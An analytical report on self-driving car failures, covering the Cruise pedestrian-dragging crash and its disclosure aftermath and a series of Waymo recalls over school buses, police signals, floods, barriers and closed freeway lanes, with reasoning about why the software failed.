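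After the impact, the car used its last tracking data to infer where it had been hit. The woman was lying face down, so low that the relevant lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

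The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

This is a plain failure of object permanence. A person had just landed in front of the car, the car had hit something, and the person was no longer visible ahead. A human driver would conclude that she was probably underneath, and Exponent says that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The missing classification didn't affect the decision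 to pull over, because after a crash the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. However, the software had the wrong location for her and didn't use later evidence to correct it.

Cruise recalled the software that November and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. The change can work even when the software has lost track of the person, but it doesn't help if the car loses track of somebody before a crash.

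More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff didn't raise the dragging themselves because they planned to let officials see it in a 45-second video of the whole event. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car touched the woman. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

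California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose what the car had done after the impact. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting early news stories that hadn't mentioned the Nissan. It didn't find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, but it hadn't interviewed them, and its clients were Cruise and GM. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry couldn't establish what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening.

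The Justice Department opened an investigation into Cruise (Liedtke, 2024, Associated Press), and so did the Securities and Exchange Commission (IoT World Today, *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*). In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a month later.

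### Waymo's recalls over a towed truck, a pole and barriers

Waymo's recalls from the same period concern much milder collisions, none of which injured anyone. The evidence is also more limited, because it comes mostly from Waymo's own short recall filings.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo says that the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The television station KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* quotes the company's explanation, a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck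 and the pickup.

The software therefore failed to predict the pickup's path, though it apparently had no problem detecting the pickup. Waymo doesn't say what path the software expected. It may have relied on the direction the pickup was pointing, a shortcut that usually works. Anyone who notices the tow truck will realise that the pickup goes wherever the tow truck takes it. An update could fix the problem generally, by making the software treat any truck and its load as joined, or it could just add an exception for vehicles towed at an angle. The filing mentions a software update but doesn't specify which kind it was.

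In May 2024, another Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) describes poles lining the alley at street level, inside yellow lines, with no kerb between them and the roadway. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the collision required four conditions. The map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the software gave the pole a "low damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

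Waymo doesn't define "damage score" in the filing, but the score presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit an object. Without such an estimate, a car would swerve around leaves and plastic bags. The software had evidently detected the pole, because it gave the pole a score, but it failed to identify the pole as solid. That is a classification failure even if the software had a suitable name for the pole.

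The recall covered 672 vehicles and combined two remedies. One improved how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, which should help with any pole. The other added hard road edges to the map, but each new edge protects the car only from a particular pole and doesn't help with unmapped ones.

Waymo's cars also repeatedly hit gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported to the agency, over two years from December 2022. It attributes them to how the software detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". A chain across a driveway is thin and reflects few lidar pulses, so the software could easily have missed it. A closed gate is much harder to miss, and if the software detected one and drove into it anyway, better sensors wouldn't have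 helped. In experiments, trained planners have also hit objects they had detected.

The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, although Waymo had finished updating them more than four months before it filed the report. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. The update seems to apply to a whole category of objects, but we can't tell whether it would help with, say, a rope or a fallen cable, because we don't know whether Waymo improved how the vehicles detect objects or how they respond after detecting them.

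NHTSA investigated the gate collisions as part of a wider inquiry into Waymo. It opened the inquiry in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing or behaving unexpectedly, 17 of which involved collisions, and closed it in July 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited the pole and barrier recalls in its decision to close the inquiry. By then, NHTSA had found 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* on the website CarComplaints. EVMagz quotes the agency as saying that some of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The quotation doesn't show whether the software had failed to detect those objects.

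### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* says federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo car and a child.

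Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, detection worked well. Object permanence wasn't the problem either, since a car can't keep track of someone it has never detected. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to allow for a child appearing before it had any sign of one.

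How obvious that possibility was depends on which agency's description is right. When NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it said that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that there were several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB's later account describes a queue at a stop sign instead. A double-parked car outside a school at drop-off time strongly suggests that a child is getting out. A queue at a stop sign is weaker evidence of that, but not negligible at that time of day.

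Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The difference would matter because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed of 17 mph but doesn't give the speed at impact. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) announced two peer-reviewed papers on comparing its cars with human drivers. Peer review can show that such methods are reasonable, but it doesn't check the figures that Waymo later used for a particular crash.

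The comparison seems to assume that the human was also driving at 17 mph and differed only in when they braked. If both brake equally hard, the gap between 14 mph and 6 mph comes from braking only about a quarter of a second sooner. Safety experts said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that avoiding a crash also depends on context and judgment, not just quick reactions. A driver who noticed the school traffic might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared.

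If the Waymo had been going one or two miles an hour more slowly, it might not have touched the girl. The distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6 in the space it had, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped it completely from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. With the slower reactions that Waymo attributes to a human, the limit would have been about 12 mph. These figures assume steady braking and ignore that the girl would have kept moving. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

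A typical human would not necessarily have done better. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and anyone driving at that speed would probably have hit the girl much harder. Waymo's claim is plausible as a statement about reaction times, but it doesn't show that the car was going at a sensible speed. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is asking about this, including how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

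A rule to slow down near schools at those hours would be a specific remedy and easy to add, but it wouldn't help with a child who runs out from behind an ice-cream van in August. For that, the car would have to estimate how likely it is that somebody is hidden from view, and set its speed according to that estimate as well as what it can see.

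## What school buses and police signals require of a driver

Lawmakers have told drivers to act as if a child might be out of sight near a stopped school bus, so drivers don't have to estimate how likely that is. The NTSB notes that Texas, for example, requires drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus.

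Stop signs on a post, on a school bus and in a crossing guard's hand require different things of a driver, even though all three are red octagons with the same word on them. At a post, the driver stops, gives way and then goes, with the sign still in full view. At a bus, the driver has to wait until the arm folds back and the lights go off. At a crossing guard's sign, the driver has to wait until the guard lets traffic go, even if the traffic light is green. Software that recognises one of these signs should have little trouble recognising the others, but it also has to work out who or what is displaying the sign, how long it applies, and which other rules it overrides.

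When NHTSA questioned Waymo about school buses in December 2025, it counted the signs on buses as traffic control devices, along with traffic lights and road markings. It asked about cars passing buses with extended stop arms, and also about cars passing buses that were preparing to load or unload, or just finishing. To avoid passing a bus at those stages, a car has to follow what the bus and its passengers are doing as well as look for a stop sign.

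### Cars that stopped and then left

NHTSA's investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street facing the right-hand side of a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, along with its crossing control arm, a bar that makes children walk well clear of the front bumper. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

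Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't detect the bus's signals from there, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus and a bus's red lights point forwards and backwards. The signals should have come into view as the car rounded the front of the bus, although stopping then would have left the car across the bus's path. A human driver in the side street would have known to stop without the signals, because children were getting off a school bus.

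The recall that Waymo filed that December had a different cause. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that a car yielding to a school bus could determine that it might be impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and then move off to get out of the way. The feature already existed, but cars began to behave like this only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

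Waymo doesn't explain the connection, but the likely sequence starts with a car stopping for a bus. Under the old method, the software predicts that the bus will stay where it is, so the car isn't in anyone's way. The new method sometimes predicts that the bus is about to move. The car then appears to be blocking a priority vehicle, so the software clears the way by driving past the stop arm.

If that is right, the bus's own signals were evidence against the prediction. A stop arm and flashing lights show that the bus is staying where it is, so a car that waits isn't delaying it. The software apparently used the signals to determine that the car had to wait, but not to determine whether waiting would delay the bus. A fire engine coming up behind would create a real conflict between waiting for the bus and clearing the way. Waymo's wording could cover such cases, but the company doesn't say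 whether there were any.

Waymo gives the following dates, all in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | A car receives the first of 12 citations |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the fault and develop a fix |
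| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 14 November | A car receives the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its recall report |

The last citation came while Waymo was still updating the fleet, so that car may not have had the new software. With the fix, the software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentions other, unspecified improvements around school buses, but it doesn't mention correcting the predictions. If the software still sometimes predicts that a loading bus will pull out, the new ranking should make that error harmless when the bus's stop arm is out. The same error could still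 matter around a vehicle without a stop arm, such as a minibus dropping off disabled passengers.

In the filing, Waymo plays down the danger by noting that no collisions occurred and that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past. The point about sensors is a weak defence, because the car in Santa Monica hit a girl who came out from behind an SUV even though, by Waymo's own account, it detected her immediately, and a school bus hides much more than an SUV. At least one of the school bus incidents could have injured someone. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

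Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said when announcing the recall that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but conceded that their behaviour "should be better". Cars with a good overall record can still behave badly around one kind of vehicle, especially one that is on the road mainly at the start and end of the school day.

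### The wrong answer in Austin

By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times, according to an NHTSA official's email to the company (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December. The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by the time *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* was published (Ekbatani, 2026).

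The NTSB has published a preliminary account of one of them. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The bus was flashing its red lights and had two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and nothing dividing the two directions, so drivers going either way had to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

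Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo, still stationary, sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo set off with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

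The software did rather well until the reply arrived. It stopped the car before confirming that it had to, and it asked whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, which were the two facts that mattered. It also kept the car still while four human drivers went past. A car that copied the surrounding drivers, the shortcut that worried Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, would probably have left with them. This is evidence that the software wasn't relying on that shortcut, though it comes from only one incident.

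Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved off to avoid impeding a priority vehicle, so the November fix probably couldn't have prevented this violation. The assistant made the immediate error, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause. Someone watching video of one car after another driving past a bus might conclude that its signals were off, but that explanation is a guess.

The software was still partly at fault, because it was driving the car and could have checked the answer against the car's own sensors. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute, whereas a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Software that accounted for this difference would need more evidence to leave than to stay. It could send the question to a second assistant, for instance, or wait until its cameras detected that the arms had folded back. Less than six weeks before the incident,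 NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria its software and its remote assistants used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus.

The other five drivers weaken the argument that passing a school bus proves a machine doesn't understand the road. Some may not have known that the law applies to oncoming traffic. Others may have noticed the signals too late, or understood them but passed anyway because they were late for work. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps in judging how dangerous the cars are, but it doesn't explain why they passed the buses.

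### Incidents after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. The agency said that most of the school bus incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents.

The two periods are of different lengths, so a majority of incidents after the update doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. If the later incidents all happened in the four months or so between the end of the update and March 2026, a bare majority in twice the time would mean that the monthly rate had roughly halved. The improvement may have been larger, because Waymo's fleet was growing and people may have become more likely to report violations after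 the first ones made the news. But schools close over Christmas, which would have reduced the later count with or without the fix. Halving the rate would still be a disappointing result for an update that was supposed to cure the defect in every car.

The remaining incidents most likely had other causes. The recall dealt with cars that drove away because they seemed to be in the way. It didn't address a remote assistant's mistake, and although Waymo made other changes at the same time, it's unclear whether any of them would help a car that can't detect a bus's signals from a side street. If several faults lead to the same violation, cars can keep passing school buses even after engineers properly fix one of them.

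In a statement to Reuters and TechCrunch, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, since the period includes the start of a new school year. But it also includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation and acts on it. The first known case of the recalled fault didn't lead to a citation.

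The published counts don't settle the matter either. In November 2026, Reuters still gave the district's earlier figure of 19 violations for Austin, along with six for Atlanta. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it linked to the recalled fault. Bot Mutiny points out that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars had encountered, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

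### When an officer disappears from view

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand and the other over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each seems to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

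An officer's order to stop remains in force when a lorry passes between the officer and the car, so the software has to remember both the officer and the order. It must compromise on how long to remember them, as it must with a cyclist hidden behind a bus. If it forgets the order at once, the car leaves too early, and if it never forgets, the car stays at the junction after the officer has left. To judge whether the officer has left, a human driver considers why the officer is no longer visible. If a lorry is blocking the view, the officer is probably behind it.

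The software also needs another signal to follow when it loses track of an officer's order, and at many junctions that would be the traffic light. Officers often hold back traffic that has a green light, so the light would then appear to permit the car to go. Whether this happened in the collision isn't public.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, raises harder cases. Somebody who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light, or an officer might send it down a route that leads to a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Hogan argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules. His example is the "traffic break", in which California police slow a freeway by weaving across all its lanes with their lights on. He had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he assumed the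 officer didn't want to be overtaken and stayed back. A Waymo car in the same position tried to get past.

Hogan had no rule for the situation and got it right by working out what the police were trying to do. He expects Waymo to learn such things "recall by recall". That may be good enough for common situations, but a company can issue a recall only after a situation has come up.

### Missing understanding or wrong priorities

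Waymo's cars may have passed school buses because the software didn't understand what a stop arm requires, or because it had the right rule but ranked another above it. Waymo's account of the recall fits the second explanation better, since the company fixed the fault by changing which rule takes priority.

The fact that the cars stopped first supports this less than it seems to, because a car that treated the sign on a bus like a sign on a post would also stop, find the way clear and go. The timing is better evidence. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which changed predictions about other road users. If the software had confused the two kinds of stop sign, cars should have been leaving too early before that release too. But NHTSA thought it likely that earlier incidents had occurred, so Waymo's claim needs checking against its records.

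Even by Waymo's account, the software lacked some understanding. The two rules conflicted only because it wrongly predicted that the car might be in the way. If it had used the stop arm to predict what the bus was about to do, the rules would usually not have conflicted. The recalled fault therefore looks like a bad prediction that led to a violation because the software also ranked the rules badly. The failure after the officer disappeared is harder to explain as a ranking error. The car seems to have lost track of an order that still applied, unless the software had stored the order and let a green light override it.

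A driver who knows what rules are for can often settle conflicts between them without a ranking. The school bus rule protects children whom drivers may not see, and a short delay to a bus can't outweigh that. Software that doesn't know the reasons has to get a ranking from engineers or training data. With 50 driving rules, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and the right order within a pair may change with the circumstances. A car shouldn't normally enter a junction on red, but edging forward a little to let an ambulance through may be sensible.

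There is still a good case for a fixed ranking of road rules and signals. Learner drivers memorise that a police officer overrides a traffic light, and they aren't expected to derive it. Engineers can also test a fixed ranking, and few parents would want a car to decide on each trip whether their child's safety matters more than a bus timetable. But a fixed ranking only resolves conflicts that somebody thought of beforehand.

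Waymo hasn't always separated the two explanations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall over freeway construction zones, the company says its cars entered the zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Both may have happened, in different incidents or in the same one.

For school buses, engineers could tell the explanations apart on a test track by parking a bus with its stop arm out and changing one thing at a time. If a car left only when a priority vehicle seemed to need the space, the ranking would be at fault. If it left after a short pause whatever else was around, it would be treating the bus as a fixed obstacle. The engineers could then switch off the bus's signals to simulate a failure and have child-sized dummies cross in front of it, some starting from behind the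 bus. A car that always waited for the stop arm but drove up to the bus at full speed when its signals were off would have learned the rule but not its purpose.

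## Floods, closed lanes and other roads that differ from the map

A stored map helps a self-driving car work out where the lanes are, but it is much less help in judging whether the car can use them right now. The road may be under half a metre of water, or a crew may have closed it overnight to lay new tarmac.

Waymo's software uses its map to predict the road, and new evidence can override that prediction. This works only if the software recognises the evidence and gives it enough weight. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, and the company issued three recalls as a result.

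### What cones, signs and water mean

A single traffic cone at the roadside may be left over from last week's roadworks, but 30 in a slanting line across a lane mean that the lane is closed, including the tarmac between the cones. On a fast road, those gaps are often several car lengths long, so software that treats each cone only as an object to avoid will find room to drive between them. To stay out of the closed lane, the software has to group the cones into a line, work out which side traffic should be on, and keep to that side even where a lorry has knocked a few cones over.

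A driver who reads a ramp closure sign still has to work out what it applies to and whether it is in force. Crews may put signs out hours before a closure starts, or leave them up after it ends.

Floodwater 5 centimetres deep looks much the same as floodwater 50 centimetres deep. Suppose an electric SUV weighs 2.3 tonnes and covers about 9 square metres. Each centimetre of water above its underside supports about 90 kilograms, so roughly 26 centimetres would float the car if none got in. The tyres would lose their grip well before that, because the water would already be carrying much of the car's weight. A current also pushes the car sideways, with a force that grows with the square of the water's speed.

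Slowing down helps in shallow water, where tyres at high speed can ride up on a film of water and stop steering the car. But it doesn't reduce buoyancy, and it keeps the car in the current for longer. A driver therefore needs some idea of the depth, perhaps from a kerb that has disappeared or from how far the water comes up other cars' wheels. A detailed map could help if it includes the height of the road surface. Still water is level, so the height of the water's edge gives the depth everywhere else, as long as the road underneath hasn't washed away.

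### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and kept driving at reduced speed. The water swept it into Salado Creek, where it stayed for days, according to Electrek (2026). Another Waymo car had been in a flood-related incident in the same city about two weeks earlier.

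The software detected a possible flood and slowed down, which is the right response to a large puddle. It evidently didn't mistake the water for dry road.

Waymo left the box for the cause empty, but it described the defect as cars that may slow without stopping on "higher speed roadways", which suggests that they would have stopped on slower ones. If so, the software could already treat floodwater as a reason to stop, but something outweighed that reason on faster roads. That was most likely the danger of another vehicle hitting a stationary car from behind.

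The software may also have been unsure how deep the water was. Slowing down is then a poor compromise, because the car should stop for deep water and drive on through a puddle. It would be better to weigh the two possible mistakes. If driving into deep water is a thousand times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about one in a thousand. On a fast road, a needless stop is more dangerous, so the threshold should be higher, but the chance implied by "potentially untraversable" would probably still exceed it.

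All this makes the fault look like a ranking error. But the software may also have had a category for dangerous water without estimating what would happen if the vehicle entered it. In that case, it detected floods well but had a limited causal understanding of them.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo said it was also working on "additional software safeguards".

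Those safeguards were meant to become the final remedy. NHTSA wrote to Waymo in May that the company hadn't yet supplied one and would have to file an amended report. Waymo doesn't appear to have announced one since.

Flooding was still a problem on November 18, when a storm left two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco under water. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, adds that a second car was disabled at another junction. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it suspended the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

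Stopping in front of the water on Oak Street was much safer than what the car in San Antonio did. But it isn't good evidence of improvement, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars may always have stopped on city streets. The Oak Street car made the opposite mistake when it failed to find a way through that human drivers had found.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

When the San Antonio car went into the creek, Waymo was already dealing with cars driving past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. This happened once in Phoenix on 11 April and five more times on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars hadn't recognised the signs.

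These closures were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if their cameras had missed every sign. The cars followed a map that showed the ramp as open, despite a closure sign in front of them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service got information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose car sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

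Waymo blamed the May events on the software's priorities, its failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. In its filing, Waymo didn't name the hazards that the software ranked too high. Merging traffic is a plausible one and would fit Slade's description. A closed lane has hardly any traffic, so software that gives too little weight to the cones may treat it as the safest lane on the freeway.

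Waymo halted freeway driving the next day and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In its original report to NHTSA, it promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended report from July, the new software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also improves how the car responds to emergency vehicles there. Waymo separately changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one.

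Waymo's remedy included measures for cars already inside a zone, which suggests that the company didn't expect its other measures to keep every car out. That was sensible engineering, but it also means the remedy allowed for some repeat incidents.

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway rides for passengers returned to Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow.

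### The traffic break and California's ban

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones, according to Rivers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives a different date for an event that sounds similar. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the department's statement that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, near Burlingame, on 5 November. If these were two separate events, the cars near Burlingame are probably among the eight incidents. But if there was only one event, and the department has the date right, the cars entered the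 closure before the 6 November update, so they can't be evidence that it failed.

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco also tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

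An outdated map can't explain this failure, because nobody had closed the road and the shoulder is never a lane for overtaking. The police were the evidence that the freeway was temporarily unusable at normal speed. A system that classed them as slow vehicles with a gap beside them might have rated passing as reasonable.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the state reached this view despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company stressed that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

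Waymo's second closed-lane recall followed on 19 November, alongside the one over hand signals. It covers the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system, whereas the first covered only the fifth. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Why the problem returned

Waymo made three rounds of changes in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but its cars still entered closed lanes after each round.

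| Changes | What Waymo changed | Next known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 April | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars on 18 May |
| 16 to 29 June | Recognition, ranking and speed in construction zones, plus operational changes | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on 9 November, by Waymo's dates |

One possible reason is that the software improved but the cars came across more closures. If an update cuts the chance of entering a closed lane from 1 in 100 closures to 1 in 500, and the cars then encounter five times as many closures, the number of incidents stays the same.

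The totals are similar, with 13 known incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The second recall covers 16% more vehicles than the first, which is too small a difference to hide a large improvement. However, the number of vehicles is a poor measure of exposure, because the recalls cover different generations of the system and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. The useful figure would be the number of closed lanes the cars encountered and correctly avoided, which Waymo hasn't published.

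It is also unclear why the second recall lists no incidents before October, even though Waymo's cars returned to freeways in late June. If there were none, the June update may have worked until the service grew, or a later release may have introduced a new fault, as Waymo says happened with school buses in August 2025. Waymo may also have started its count only in October.

The best documented cases all involve Waymo, partly because it has the largest driverless service in the United States and NHTSA publishes its recall reports. A company that keeps a person at the wheel may have no such incidents on record because the person steers away in time, and robotaxi fleets in China don't file recall reports with NHTSA. Tesla's clip of a car going around a giant puddle shows one success that the company chose to share. We can't tell from this evidence whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than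 others at judging closed or flooded roads.

An incomplete fix explains some of the recurrence better than exposure does. The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones, so even a fully effective remedy for the April events might not have prevented those in May. The 6 November update also seems narrow. If it only steered cars away from known closures, cars that met an unlisted one would have behaved as before.

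The May events were probably not bad luck. If 100 Waymo cars had passed the same closure that day, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into it, the probability of seven or more doing so would have been less than one in 10 billion. Unless the seven cars entered at several sites, something about that arrangement of cones must have made the software fail repeatedly. This was what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a reproducible failure, and it needs a more specific explanation than the difficulty of driving.

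The most ambitious explanation is that the software has no general concept of a closed road. People with that concept can recognize a closure from a sign, a row of cones, a strip of tape or a police car parked across the lane, even in combinations they have never seen. Waymo's cars failed with signs and then with cones, and one also tried to get past a moving line of police cars. Failures with such different cues are better evidence of a missing concept than any number of failures with one cue.

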